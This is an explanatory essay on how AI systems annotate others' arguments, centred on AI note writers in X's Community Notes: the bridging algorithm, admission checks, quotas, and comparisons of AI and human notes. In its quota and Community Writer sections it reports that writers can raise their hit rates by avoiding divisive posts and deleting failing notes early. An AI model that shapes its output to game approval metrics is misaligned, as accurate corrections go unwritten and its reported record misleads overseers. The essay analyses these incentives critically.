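# How an AI should behave when it annotates someone else's argument

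## What it means to annotate an argument

An annotation is a comment tied to a specific part of someone else's text. Teachers write annotations in the margins of essays, and newspapers print them beside politicians' speeches. AI systems now write them in public too. They draft fact-check notes for posts on X, answer users who ask whether a post is true, and put a political label and a list of opposing views under opinion columns in the Los Angeles Times. How such a system should behave is an open question. It has to do more than get the facts right, because much of what people publish is argument that mixes facts, forecasts, values and jokes in one paragraph, and sometimes in one sentence.

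The *Web Annotation Data Model* (2017), a web standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), describes an annotation as having a "target", which is the thing being commented on, and a "body", which is somehow "about" the target. The body can come from a person, an organisation or a piece of software, and the standard explicitly mentions machine-learning systems. The model doesn't require the target's author to know that the annotation exists.

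### Author, reader, host, annotator

Four parties have a stake in a comment of this kind. The author wrote the text. The reader sees the text and the comment together. The host is the platform or publisher that displays the comment and sets the rules for it. The annotator is the AI system that writes the comment.

Authors usually do not ask for the annotations on their work. A newspaper commissions the comments under its own columns. According to Meta's *Community Notes* page, anyone who sees a post on Facebook, Instagram or Threads can request a note on it, while the author can only request an additional review of an existing note. Authors on X can also request an additional review. X says that notes do not represent the company's viewpoint and that its teams cannot edit them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. Times Insights* page, the paper's editorial staff do not create the analysis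 under its columns, and the analysis makes "no judgment" on a piece's quality or viewpoint. An author with a complaint will not find an editor who wrote the comment or stands behind it, so the annotator's own conduct matters a good deal.

People fought over annotation long before AI systems took part. Third Voice, a 1999 browser plug-in that let users leave notes on other people's sites, closed in 2001, as Glenn Fleishman recounts in Glog's *Citation, Appropriation, and Fair Use* (2016). The best-documented dispute came in March 2016 over News Genius, an offshoot of a song-lyrics site, whose tool let anyone highlight a sentence on almost any web page and comment beside it. Ella Dawson, who wrote a personal blog about living with herpes, found her posts covered in notes, some of them by the service's own editor. According to Dale (2016), in *Genius Web Annotator vs. One Young Woman With a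 Blog*, she asked for a link for reporting abuse on every annotation and a way for sites to opt out. Genius refused the opt-out, arguing that publishers would use it to cut off conversations they disagreed with. It added a "report abuse" button after a member of Congress wrote to its chief executive, as Ingram (2016) reported in *Genius*. In the tool's defense, Gawker's *The Outrage Over People Potentially Being Mean on News Genius Isn't News* observed that it changed none of the author's words, and that readers saw the notes only if they installed a plug-in or altered the web address. The same technique also produced work that is hard to object to. Dale describes seven climate scientists using a rival tool, Hypothesis, to go through a Wall Street Journal op-ed piece by piece, with sources.

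Gawker's defence does not apply to X, where a successful note appears on the post itself for everyone. People who post on X also cannot block notes the way some bloggers blocked Genius in 2016, when the developer Vijith Assar released a script that made a blog's text unreadable to Genius (VICE, *There's Now a Script to Block Genius From Annotating Your Website*).

The dispute left a rough sense of which authors can object. *Involving page owners in annotation* (2016), from the makers of the annotation tool Hypothesis, summarises interviews with 13 people, including software developers and specialists in online abuse. Many wanted authors to be able to opt out, and some thought nobody should annotate a personal blog unless its owner had opted in. Several thought government pages and the news media should be open to annotation. They agreed less about a compromise in which authors state a preference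 and the service overrides it when the public interest demands. Randi Lee Harper, who worked on preventing online abuse, paraphrased that offer as "we think you should have consent but not really". By these standards, a newspaper columnist's work is open to annotation, but a post about a landlord by somebody with two hundred followers is not, or not clearly. The same annotator may well comment on both.

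### Kinds of comment

A note is a short sourced comment that corrects a post or adds context. A verdict is a judgment that a claim is true, false or mixed. A counter-view is an opposing argument attached to an opinion piece. A slant label places a text on a political scale, such as "center left", and a balance rating scores how evenly a text treats the sides of a dispute.

Notes and verdicts usually concern a single claim, and a reader can check them against a source. Slant labels and balance ratings concern a whole text, so an author who wants to contest one often has no particular sentence to point to. A counter-view may answer one claim or the column's entire thesis.

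W3C's standard lists "assessing", "classifying", "commenting" and "describing" as separate motives for an annotation. This gives some support to the Los Angeles Times's view that it can place a column on the political spectrum without judging it. Whether a reader who sees "center left" above an argument also distinguishes classifying from assessing is an empirical question.

### The order of decisions

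*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) divides automated note writing into four stages: selecting a post, researching it, synthesising the evidence and composing the note. Several of the researchers work on Community Notes, the system in which X's contributors propose and rate notes on posts, and their proposal leaves the rating to humans. An annotator of an argument needs a more detailed sequence. It has to decide whether to comment, which sentence to comment on, what to say, what to cite, how to phrase it, and when to stay silent after all.

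Li and colleagues suggest giving priority for comment to posts with a large predicted audience, posts that users have flagged, and posts likely to be misleading. They explain the last group as posts where a note has "a strong potential to be marked helpful", but this is a slightly different criterion, because a post can mislead many people even if no note would satisfy raters from both camps.

Choosing which sentences to check is a research field in itself, known as check-worthiness. *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) uses a common definition, under which a statement is check-worthy if it makes a verifiable assertion about the world and the public has some reason to care whether it is true. Statements can then be sorted into important factual claims, unimportant factual claims, and those that make no factual claim. An annotator can therefore find a real error in an unimportant claim and have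 good reason to leave it alone.

The sorting takes judgment. In *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings*, Goldin, Wigderson and colleagues (2025) had three people each mark up the same 100 sentences from the Israeli parliament. On 35 of the sentences, the three disagreed about which claims the sentence contained, a question that comes before whether any claim is worth checking. The general-purpose GPT models the team tried also did rather poorly at picking out check-worthy sentences, while models trained on the team's labelled examples did much better. Much of the skill may therefore lie in learning what a particular community thinks needs checking, which is a problem for an annotator whose readers belong to several communities.

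The next three decisions are closer to ordinary editorial work. An annotator that finds a doubtful figure can correct it, add the figure that the author left out, or present the other side's interpretation of the same data. It can cite the city's records or a landlords' association, though some readers will dismiss the association without reading what it says. It can write "the author ignores the rise in interest rates" or "interest rates also rose in these years". Both sentences give the same information about interest rates, but the first also makes a claim about the author, and the annotator probably doesn't know whether the author ignored the rise or an editor cut it for length.

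Staying silent comes last because deciding not to comment after doing the research is different from never starting. Before the research, the annotator can only guess from reading the text that a comment would help. Afterwards it may find that the claim holds up, that good sources conflict, or that the error is too small to matter, and decide not to comment. A host that wants an annotation under every column removes this option.

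### Three norms

We can judge these decisions by three norms. Fairness means applying the same threshold for commenting, the same demand for evidence and the same tone to texts on every side of a dispute. Deference to the author means reading the text as its author meant it and leaving judgements of value to the author, but it does not require the annotator to leave a wrong number unchallenged. Reader autonomy means leaving readers able to judge for themselves, which in practice favours giving them the evidence along with a conclusion, or instead of one.

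The norms can conflict. Suppose one columnist writes that a law caused construction to fall, and another writes that construction has fallen since the law passed. Most readers of either column will conclude that the law caused the decline. An annotator that defers to the exact words will correct the first columnist but not the second. If one political side words its claims more carefully, this will also be unfair to the other side.

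### A paragraph on rent control

The following paragraph, with every figure in it, is invented. It could come from a column in any large city's newspaper.

> Since the rent cap came in ten years ago, permits for new apartments in this city have fallen by 40 percent. If the council tightens the cap again in the spring, half of our small landlords will sell up by 2032. It is wrong to protect people who already have a lease at the expense of people still looking for one. My daughter has been on waiting lists for so long that she plans to leave her place in line to her grandchildren.

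The first sentence is the natural one to annotate. Goldin and colleagues' scheme would class it as a claim about a "quantity in the past or present", and *Calibrating Small Language Models for Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* (2026) instructs its model to rank quantitative claims about matters that affect a whole society highest. An annotator could attach either a note or a verdict to it. But suppose that the city's records confirm the 40 percent, and that permits in a neighbouring city without a cap fell by 35 percent over the same years. A verdict of "true" would then be correct but would leave most readers believing that the cap caused the drop. A verdict of "false" would attribute to the author a causal claim that they only hinted at. The fact-checking organisation PolitiFact considers whether a statement leaves a misleading impression when it chooses what to check, so there is precedent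 for addressing the hint. A note giving both cities' figures, with a link to each, seems the best choice here because it responds to what the author actually wrote and gives the reader what the sentence left out.

Human practice suggests leaving the forecast without a note. A student fellow at the journalism institute RJI asked the heads of three American fact-checking operations how they chose claims around the 2018 midterm elections, and reported that opinions and predictions don't work as claims to check. Nobody can judge the forecast about the landlords before 2032. Still, Goldin and colleagues class a prediction as a type of claim, separate from sentences that make no claim, and that seems right, since people have better and worse grounds for predictions. If the council tightened the cap once before, a note could report how many small landlords sold in the years that followed. A counter-view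 could cite an economist who expects fewer of them to leave.

The third sentence is a value judgement, and no record in the city's archive can settle whether something is wrong. An annotator who attached a note or a verdict would be treating the sentence as a factual claim. The annotator could offer a counter-view, such as the argument that sitting tenants have built their lives around a home and lose more by a forced move than a newcomer gains. Whether the column needs one depends on what the host has asked for, and readers of an opinion page presumably know that rent control has supporters. However, the phrase "at the expense of" presupposes that protecting tenants harms people who are still searching, which economists can study. An annotator could fairly add evidence on this premise, provided that it does not present the evidence as a correction of the moral view resting on it.

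An annotator should leave the joke without a note. PolitiFact allows politicians a "license for hyperbole", and a columnist deserves at least as much. The form that Community Notes contributors fill in also lets them judge a post not misleading because it is clearly satire or expresses a personal opinion, according to a copy of the data on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets. The form also lists satire as a reason for judging a post misleading, presumably because people sometimes mistake a joke for news, but nobody will make that mistake here. If an annotator replied with the average waiting time for an apartment, the number would be true and even relevant, but the annotator would have misread the author.

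The remaining annotations rate the paragraph as a whole. *VEX-Bench* (2026) includes a five-point scale of checkability, from pure opinion at 1 to text densely packed with falsifiable assertions at 5. This paragraph would probably score 3 because it mixes specific claims with rhetoric. That score can help an annotator decide whether to look closer, but it doesn't identify which sentence to check. A slant label would most likely be right of centre, because that is usually where opposition to rent control falls in American politics. Yet the author's stated reason is concern for people who cannot find a home, which many readers on the left share. A balance rating would be low, which would be accurate because the author set out to argue one side, but a reader could easily mistake the low score for a fault in the column.

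## X's AI note writers and the vote that decides what is shown

If someone posted the rent-control paragraph on X, an AI annotator could draft a note about permits in the neighbouring city. The public would see the note only if people who usually disagree with each other had rated it helpful. Every note on X has to pass this vote, whether a person or a machine wrote it. X started the system in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch and renamed it Community Notes in November 2022, when notes began appearing directly under posts.

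### From a proposal to a displayed note

New contributors start as raters and can earn the right to write notes by rating accurately. A writer picks a post, marks it as misleading or not misleading, and adds a short note, usually with a link to a source. Other contributors rate the note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and pick reasons from a list, such as "cites good sources" or "note not needed". The bridging algorithm uses these ratings to give the note one of three statuses. Only notes with helpful status appear under the post for everyone. The other two statuses are unhelpful and "Needs More Ratings", where most notes stay.

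Many of those notes lack ratings. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, report that a note generally needs at least ten ratings to be classed as helpful and five to be classed as unhelpful. They work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind X and the Grok language models. In June 2026, 54% of the notes awaiting more ratings had fewer than ten. Other notes have dozens of ratings, most of them favourable, but only from raters on one side. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a 2026 study by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, describes a filter that holds back notes whose early ratings split sharply by viewpoint.

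The public therefore sees few of the notes that people write, and sees them late. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites an earlier study by De and colleagues, *Supernotes*, which found that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never show any. *Needs More Ratings* also cites evidence that notes have historically appeared after roughly 80% of a post's engagement was over. Faster writing could shorten the delay, but it doesn't fix the shortage of raters, and each extra note leaves the same volunteers less time for the others.

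### The bridging algorithm

The designers rejected a simple count of votes early on. Jay Baxter, who works on the algorithm, explained in Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes* that the team wanted notes that people across the political spectrum would find helpful. It also had to resist manipulation, which is harder when the data and the code are public. So the algorithm tries to predict each rating from four quantities:

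> rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

A helpful rating counts as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0. The overall mean is the general level of ratings in the system. The rater intercept is high for people who call most notes helpful and low for harsh raters. The rater factor places a person on a scale of viewpoint, which the algorithm infers only from patterns of agreement, so raters don't have to declare a party. The note factor measures how strongly a note appeals to one end of that scale. When the two factors have the same sign, their product is positive, which raises the predicted rating.

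The note intercept is the approval that remains after accounting for raters' generosity and shared viewpoint, and helpful status depends mainly on it. The algorithm estimates all these values together, looking for the set that best reproduces people's ratings, with a penalty on large values. Because the penalty is heavier for intercepts than for factors, the algorithm tends to attribute a note's support to viewpoint when viewpoint can explain it.

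Suppose the overall mean is 0.4 and ten people rate two notes. None is especially generous or harsh, so their intercepts are zero. Eight have a factor of −1 and two have +1. Each note gets eight helpful ratings and two unhelpful ones.

The first note wins over six of the eight raters at −1 and both raters at +1. Its average rating is 0.75 on the first side and 1 on the second, which means that:

> 0.4 + note intercept − note factor = 0.75
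>
> 0.4 + note intercept + note factor = 1

The solution is a note intercept of 0.475 and a note factor of 0.125. The second note wins all eight raters at −1 and neither of the other two. Its averages are 1 and 0, so its intercept is only 0.1 and its factor is −0.5. X's documentation has long given 0.40 as the basic threshold for helpful status. The first note would clear it and the second would not, although a count of votes has them tied. (The example leaves out the penalty, which would pull both intercepts toward zero.)

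A high intercept is evidence of agreement, which often but not always goes with accuracy. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines in which 97% of the notes examined were entirely accurate. But those notes had passed the vote, and an accurate note can fail because one side dislikes what it says, as has happened with corrections of election rumours. The scoring also uses a single scale of viewpoint, so if a dispute between landlords and tenants cuts across the usual political camps, a note could please landlords of both parties and look like a consensus.

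### How an AI writer gets in

X announced a pilot for AI writers in July 2025 and admitted the first on 2 September. At the announcement, X said the bots were meant to help human contributors, not replace them, and could gain and lose abilities over time, according to BetaNews' *X turns to AI-powered bots to write Community Notes to clarify posts*. The writers use an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software fetch posts, submit notes and look up how people rated them. Raters see these notes labelled as AI-generated.

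The developer of an AI note writer needs an X account with a verified email address and phone number. The bot then writes practice notes, and X runs three automatic checks on the latest 50. At least 95% must have working links, and at least 98% must pass a classifier for harassment and abuse. The third check uses ClaimOpinion, a small language model trained on past ratings, to predict whether raters will find that a note addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. At least 30% of the bot's notes must score above the 20th percentile of existing helpful notes, and no more than 30% may score below the 5th percentile.

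This is a fairly low bar. By definition, 80% of existing helpful notes score above the bottom fifth, and a newcomer needs only 30% of its notes to do so. The three checks also don't establish that a cited page supports the note. The main test comes later, when raters judge the published notes. Miller and colleagues count 65 accounts that began the process. Of these, 32 published notes for rating, 13 never wrote the 50 practice notes, five failed the ClaimOpinion check, and 15 qualified but published nothing.

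An AI writer cannot comment on whatever it likes. It picks from four feeds that X builds out of signals from users. Some signals are explicit, when people press "Request a Community Note", and some are implicit, when for instance somebody replies to a post by asking Grok whether it is true. X also gives weight to how well a person's earlier requests turned out. Miller and colleagues give these figures for June 2026:

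| Feed | Posts a day | Median age of post | Share of all posts with a helpful human note that the feed contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 428 | 10.1 hours | 24% |
| Large | 2,308 | 10.0 hours | 53% |
| XL | 6,489 | 8.8 hours | 70% |
| XXL | 24,389 | 3.1 hours | 73% |

Posts in the two smaller feeds have several explicit requests, while a single implicit signal is enough for the XXL feed. New writers get only the Small feed. To get the larger feeds, they must have written at least 100 notes, with a hit rate of at least 5% and no more than 10% of notes rated unhelpful. The XXL feed also requires at least 100 more helpful notes than unhelpful ones over the past 90 days. A writer that wants to annotate posts early must therefore first qualify on posts that are typically ten hours old, which most of their audience has probably already seen.

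### A quota tied to the vote

Once admitted, a writer may submit only so many notes a day, and the limit depends on its hit rate:

> hit rate = (helpful notes − unhelpful notes) ÷ all counted notes

Suppose a writer has 100 counted notes, of which 14 are helpful, four are unhelpful and 82 have no decision. Its hit rate is (14 − 4) ÷ 100, or 10%, and it may submit 50 notes a day. With 22 helpful notes and two unhelpful ones, its hit rate would be 20% and its limit 500, the maximum. The limit rises faster at higher hit rates. A hit rate of 5% allows 15 notes a day and 15% allows 200, so each extra percentage point adds seven notes a day between 5% and 10%, and 60 between 15% and 20%.

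X uses the higher of two hit rates, one over the last 100 notes and one over the last 14 days. The 14-day rate leaves out notes that have no decision and fewer than ten ratings, so that writers aren't penalized for covering posts few people see. The limit cannot exceed five times the writer's daily average over the past month, so the writer that averaged 50 notes a day before reaching a 20% hit rate would get 250 at first. If three of a writer's last five decided notes were unhelpful, the limit drops to five a day, and if eight of the last ten were, it drops to two.

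These rules are strict by human standards. Among notes with enough ratings to count, human writers average 10.4% rated helpful and 9.0% rated unhelpful, so their hit rate, the difference between the two, is 1.4%. An AI writer with that record would be limited to five notes a day, the minimum allowance.

The quota also gives a writer a reason to withhold some notes. Another note can be expected to raise the hit rate only if its chance of being rated helpful, minus its chance of being rated unhelpful, is greater than the current hit rate. Suppose a writer has a hit rate of 18%, and a possible note has a 25% chance of being rated helpful and a 10% chance of being rated unhelpful. The difference is 15 points, so submitting the note would probably lower the writer's quota, even if the note is correct and the post has misled a million people. A developer can improve the hit rate by writing better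 notes or by avoiding posts on which raters disagree, and the formula doesn't distinguish between the two. X wants this to some extent, since raters' time is scarce, but it leaves readers of divisive posts with fewer notes.

### X's own writer

X also runs its own AI writer, the Community Writer. Miller and colleagues describe how it works, and SpaceXAI has released the code. The Community Writer makes roughly the sequence of decisions that any annotator has to make, and it makes a prediction about raters at almost every step.

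The first step is to choose a post. A program called the Notable Post Model estimates whether a post will end up with a helpful note from anybody. It uses the text, the numbers of views, likes and replies, and facts about the author, including follower count and how earlier notes on that author's posts fared. Using the history of notes is sensible for forecasting, but it may be unfair, because if two people post the same sentence, the one with a history of notes may be more likely to get another.

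Then two language models, Grok 4.20 and CN Grok, research the post and draft notes. Grok 4.20 works from detailed instructions, while CN Grok is a version with extra training on Community Notes data to write what people have previously found helpful. Both can search the web and X, examine images and video, and decline to write if a post needs no context or good sources are missing. CN Grok is also given the sources that users most often suggested in their requests. Each model can produce up to three drafts, and ClaimOpinion selects the best one from each.

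Models called rejectors then filter the drafts. The Helpfulness Rejector predicts whether a draft will win helpful status, and is more lenient when more users have asked for a note. The Recent Context Rejector compares the draft with the writer's 100 latest successes and 100 latest failures, to avoid repeating mistakes. The Screenshot Rejector examines images of the post and the cited pages. If a note says that a photograph comes from a different event, the source must contain that exact photograph. This step comes closest to checking whether the evidence supports the note, but it applies only to posts with media.

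If the system handled a post within 45 minutes of publication, it can process the post again after that period, when more users may have requested a note or suggested sources. If it has published a note that hasn't reached helpful status, it considers a revision after one hour and again after three. A separate filter blocks revisions that are too similar to the original.

Finally, the Community Writer deletes notes that are doing badly. Every 60 seconds it fetches the ratings on its published notes, grouped by the raters' viewpoint, and estimates each note's chances. It can delete a note after three ratings if the forecast is clear enough. A deleted note still counts in the writer's total, but a note that ends up rated unhelpful also subtracts one from its helpful notes. Early deletion therefore protects the hit rate as well as saving raters' time. It also makes the writer's rate of unhelpful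 notes lower than its drafting alone would produce, so Miller and colleagues also report a combined rate of unhelpful and deleted notes.

The system discards most of the posts in the XXL feed. Over four weeks in June 2026, the feed contained 682,889 posts. The Notable Post Model let through 116,649, the language models drafted notes for 76,787, and the rejectors let the system submit notes on 8,981. Raters gave helpful status to notes on 946 posts, or about one in 720 of the posts in the feed. The Notable Post Model also removes some posts on which a human wrote a helpful note. The feed contained 73% of all such posts, and 56% remained after this filter.

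The system drops most of these posts before researching them. Of the posts that the language models did research, more than nine in ten led to no submitted note. Sometimes the models declined to write one, but more often the rejectors stopped a draft, largely because raters seemed unlikely to approve it. A true, useful note on a bitterly disputed post can also fail that test.

### Results in June 2026

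In those four weeks, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes on X and 52% of those that reached helpful status, according to Miller and colleagues. Its notes received 22% of all ratings and 55% of the views of helpful notes. On posts where it and another writer both proposed a note that stayed up, its note came first 60% of the time. Of the ratings on its notes, 29% went to notes that reached helpful status, compared with 17% for X's "top writers", who make up only 3.5% of active human writers. Early deletion accounts for part of that efficiency, since a deleted note stops collecting ratings.

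Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had notes only from AI writers, 30% had notes only from people, and 28% had notes from both. Miller and colleagues conclude that AI writing adds to human writing. They suggest that where only AI writers had proposed notes, people saw the AI note, found it helpful and decided not to write another. That may well be true in many cases, but it is also possible that nobody else would have noticed the post, or that people have stopped writing notes where an AI usually writes one first.

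Their growth figure gives some reason for doubt. The daily number of helpful notes from all writers rose by 86% between the start of September 2025, just before the first AI writer, and September 2026. If the Community Writer still had its June share of 52%, everyone else was producing 48% of 1.86 times the old volume, or about 0.89 times as much as before. Human writers would then be producing at least a tenth fewer helpful notes. AI may not be the cause, since Indicator, which covers digital deception, reported in 2025 that the number of people writing notes each month had mostly declined that year. R Street Institute found that human writers still proposed a fairly steady 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month through the winter.

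### What raters thought of the earlier AI notes

R Street Institute's study covers the first seven months, from September 2025 to March 2026, and uses X's public data on 423,915 notes. Twenty-four AI accounts wrote 31,464 of them, or 7.4%. Raters gave helpful status to 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. Among notes that reached a decision either way, the helpful share was 88.8% for AI notes and 68.5% for human ones. AI notes needed about 304 ratings per helpful note, compared with 908 for human notes. The median time to a decision was similar, at 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human notes.

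The study goes too far in treating the 88.8% as a measure of quality. That figure leaves out every note that the filter for one-sided support held back, so a writer that avoids divisive posts will score well. A writer that deletes failing notes early would also score well. The AI writers chose from feeds of posts on which users had asked for a note, while people could write on anything. AI also did better on political notes, with 15.8% reaching helpful status against 5.7% for people, but the two groups may have picked very different political posts. Only a trial in which both write on the same posts can separate the effect of the writing from the effect of post selection.

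The Community Writer's results from June suggest that the choice of posts matters. It submitted notes on posts from the four main feeds, and between 7.9% and 10.5% of those posts got a helpful note, depending on the feed. That is roughly half the 18.0% that R Street found for AI notes over the winter. The two studies count differently, so the comparison is loose, but one would expect a drop when AI writers move on from the most requested posts to harder ones.

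R Street found that when raters marked an AI note "not helpful," they said no note was needed 50.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for human notes. They complained about opinion or bias less often for AI notes than for human ones. Many rejected notes were accurate but beside the point. One correctly identified the origin of a meme character in a post that was only making a joke. Another established that a public figure had been at a conference in Germany, when the post was about what people discussed there. A note on the rent-control columnist's joke would be the same kind of error.

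The interface may contribute to this. Of the posts they annotated, human writers marked 82.4% as misleading and the rest as not misleading. AI writers marked 100% as misleading, because the API gives them no other option. A developer can still build a bot that skips more posts. R Street describes an independent developer whose first version produced too many poor notes until he added a stronger filter for satire and rhetoric. In *World's First AI Community Note*, nathanpmyoung says he planned to have his bot search by keywords instead of the post's full text, because the wording is often biased or confusing for a language model.

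### Few writers, and one owner

A few AI accounts quickly came to write a large share of the notes. In November 2025, Columbia Journalism Review reported that eight AI accounts wrote between 5 and 10% of the notes the public saw each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of them, by Indicator's count. R Street had expected AI to write 10 to 20% of all proposed notes by the middle of the year, but in June the Community Writer alone wrote 41%. Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* follows AI's share over time, including notes that AI and people write together.

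Human note writing was concentrated too. Indicator reported in 2025 that the top 1% of authors wrote almost a third of helpful notes in 2024, and the top 7.5% wrote half. But X had at least 30,000 active authors a month that year, so even the top 7.5% would have been more than 2,000 people, who presumably made different mistakes and had different blind spots. Eight accounts provide less variety, and even less if several share an operator.

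For a while outsiders did not know who the operators were. R Street said it could not identify them, yet elsewhere in the same study it described the most productive ones as small-scale operators, often individuals, and argued on that basis against state AI laws that would burden them. In May Indicator wrote of "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". Then in September Miller and colleagues described the Community Writer, which runs on several accounts. It needs more than one because one account can submit at most 500 notes, and in June it submitted notes on about 1,340 posts a day from the four main feeds. In October DiResta (2026), who studies online rumours and had built a note writer herself, reported in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that the six AI writers that dominate Community Notes all belong to X. A headline over her work at Indicator that month, in *Briefing*,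 complained that X had handed fact-checking to the crowd and then taken the crowd's place.

X's answer is that human raters still decide which notes are shown. Keith Coleman, a vice-president of product at X, told Indicator in May that "people clearly value notes from AI writers". He cited the growing number of visible AI notes and said some of the most active contributors had asked for new features for them. Miller and colleagues, who include Coleman, argue in more detail that the API changed how people and machines write notes but left the decision about display to human raters. The Community Writer uses only the public API and has to meet the same admission tests and quota as its competitors. Users' requests determine which posts it sees, and anybody can inspect its code.

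Much of this is persuasive. X's writer cannot get a note shown to the public by itself, and most of its notes are never shown, although many fail because they get too few ratings, not because raters reject them. The claim of equal treatment is weaker. Miller and colleagues mention that X prohibits developers from using its API or content to train a foundation or frontier model, while CN Grok is a Grok model with extra training on Community Notes data. The Community Writer can also search all public posts on X, where election officials often publish their explanations. DiResta's bot could do so only if she paid for access.

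Raters also vote on one note at a time. Suppose the Community Writer drafted notes on one party's false claims twice as often as on the other's equally false ones. Each note could be accurate, fair in tone and acceptable to both sides, and each could pass. The bias would be in which posts got no note, and raters can address those only by requesting or writing notes themselves. With thousands of independent writers, people with different interests partly make up for each other's omissions. When one company's system writes half of the visible notes, its choice of posts has a much larger effect on which authors the public sees corrected. That company also sets the feeds, the quota and the scoring rule.

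## A field trial comparing AI notes with human notes

Li and Bakker, two researchers at MIT, ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026, a trial they describe in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026). It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the same set of posts. Comparing these notes helps show whether AI writers write better notes than people or only get easier posts, which platform-wide figures can't show. The notes received 108,169 ratings from 42,521 ordinary Community Notes contributors. Both researchers had earlier worked with X's Community Notes team on the four-stage proposal for automated note writing.

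People wrote notes on only 814 of the 1,597 posts, so about half of the AI notes were on posts with no human note. When the researchers repeated their main comparisons on the 814 posts alone, the results changed little.

### How the writer worked

For each post that X's users had flagged, the system collected the text, the time of posting, any images or video stills, and whatever the post quoted or replied to. A fast version of Grok then searched the web and X. Li and Bakker told it to look first at who had written the post and how people in the replies had taken it, and to report any sign of a parody account or a joke. They also told it to look for sources from left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets that confirmed or refuted the post.

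Next, GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, read the post and the evidence and either wrote a note, declared that no note was needed, or declared that there was not enough evidence. No note was needed if the claims were accurate, if the post was mostly opinion or personal experience, or if it was a joke and commenters had understood it as one. The model could write a note only if the evidence clearly showed that a main claim was false, or misleading enough to misinform a reasonable reader. If in doubt, it had to leave the post alone.

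If the answer was yes, the same model wrote a note of under 280 characters that cited at least one of the sources. Before submitting the note, the system checked its links, its length and its score from X's ClaimOpinion model.

The posts that the AI writer declined to annotate give some idea of how good its judgement was. Of those it judged to need no note, 38.6% later got a human note, but only 7.8% got one that reached helpful status. Of those it declined for lack of evidence, 45.1% got a human note and 12.2% got one that reached helpful status. People wrote notes on 94% of the sports posts it had declined for lack of evidence, compared with 33% of the political ones, so on sports, at least, there was often material for a note that the model had failed to find.

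### Why the raw results mislead

The AI writer did worse than human writers on X's own measure. Raters gave helpful status to 13.07% of the AI notes and 18.02% of the human ones. But the AI notes usually came later, because X let AI writers see a post only after users had flagged it. The AI notes also received fewer ratings, with a median of 22 against 51 for the human notes.

Fewer ratings mean a lower score, even if raters like a note just as much. X's algorithm treats every note roughly as if it began with nine ratings of zero helpfulness. According to *Needs More Ratings*, the note intercept, which is the score that mainly decides helpful status, works out at about:

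> note intercept = average approval × ratings ÷ (ratings + 9)

Average approval here means the support that remains after adjusting for raters' generosity and viewpoint. If two notes both have an average approval of 0.50, the one with 51 ratings has an intercept of 0.50 × 51 ÷ 60, or 0.425, which is above the usual threshold of 0.40. The one with 22 ratings has an intercept of 0.50 × 22 ÷ 31, or about 0.355, so it stays hidden.

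There are some simple ways to make the comparison fairer, such as dropping notes with few ratings or keeping only human notes written within an hour of the AI note on the same post:

| Notes compared | AI: helpful status | Human: helpful status | AI: unhelpful status | Human: unhelpful status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notes | 13.07% | 18.02% | 1.12% | 4.13% |
| At least 10 ratings | 18.72% | 20.94% | 1.51% | 4.28% |
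| At least 30 ratings | 27.94% | 27.04% | 0.59% | 4.55% |
| Written within an hour of each other | 21.58% | 22.79% | 2.11% | 6.05% |

The gap in helpful status closes as the conditions become more equal, but the AI notes don't take a clear lead. The filters also discard many notes. Requiring 30 ratings keeps 64% of the human notes but only 42% of the AI ones, and the matched sample has just 405 notes. When we require 30 ratings and keep only posts with both kinds of note, the human notes are slightly ahead again, at 27.0% against 23.9%, though that difference could easily be chance. The AI notes' lower rate of unhelpful status is much more robust.

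The human figure is about twice the 8.9% that R Street Institute found for human notes across the platform, and almost exactly the 18.0% it found for AI notes. When people write on the kind of post that AI writers get, they seem to do about as well as AI writers generally do. Much of the AI lead in the platform-wide data therefore probably comes from differences in the posts being annotated.

### Comparing ratings directly

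The researchers' main remedy was to ignore status and model each rating separately. The model predicts a rating from the rater's viewpoint and whether AI wrote the note, and allows for differences in note quality and rater generosity. A note with 22 ratings is not penalised for having few ratings, but it contributes fewer observations. For raters in the political centre, Li and Bakker estimate that an AI note was about 10 percentage points more likely to get a helpful rating. On the raw 0-to-1 scale, the estimate is 0.104 for all posts and 0.096 for the 814 posts with both kinds of note.

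The average shares of ratings per note show the same pattern:

| Raters' viewpoint | AI notes: helpful | Human notes: helpful | AI notes: unhelpful | Human notes: unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 79.6% | 68.1% | 18.0% | 28.7% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% | 7.6% | 18.4% |
| Right | 73.1% | 67.5% | 23.7% | 28.6% |

One weakness of this method is that different people rated the AI notes and the human notes. *Needs More Ratings* points out that raters usually find a note because the post appeared in their feed. Many will already have a view of the topic. Later raters may also differ from early ones. Controlling for the time since a note was written left the AI advantage unchanged at 0.105, which makes differences between early and later raters less of a concern but doesn't address differences in whose feeds showed the post.

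The common-rater comparison deals with this by including only people who rated every note on a given post and recalculating each note's score from their ratings alone. AI notes scored 0.21 on average and human notes 0.18, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. X's own scores, based on all raters, showed no real difference (0.25 for AI notes and 0.24 for human notes). The common raters were about as generous and as politically mixed as raters in general. But an average gain of 0.03 is small compared with a threshold of 0.40, and would change the outcome only for notes already close to it.

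The difference looks smaller still when the same person judged an AI note and a human note on the same post. In 71% of these comparisons, the rater gave both notes the same rating. The AI note was rated higher in 54.4% of the rest, or about 16% of all comparisons, and the human note in about 13% of all comparisons. On X's official scores, the AI note scored higher in 52.3% of pairs of notes on the same post, but in only 46.4% when every post counts equally. Neither figure is clearly different from 50%, although those scores still carry the penalty for having fewer ratings.

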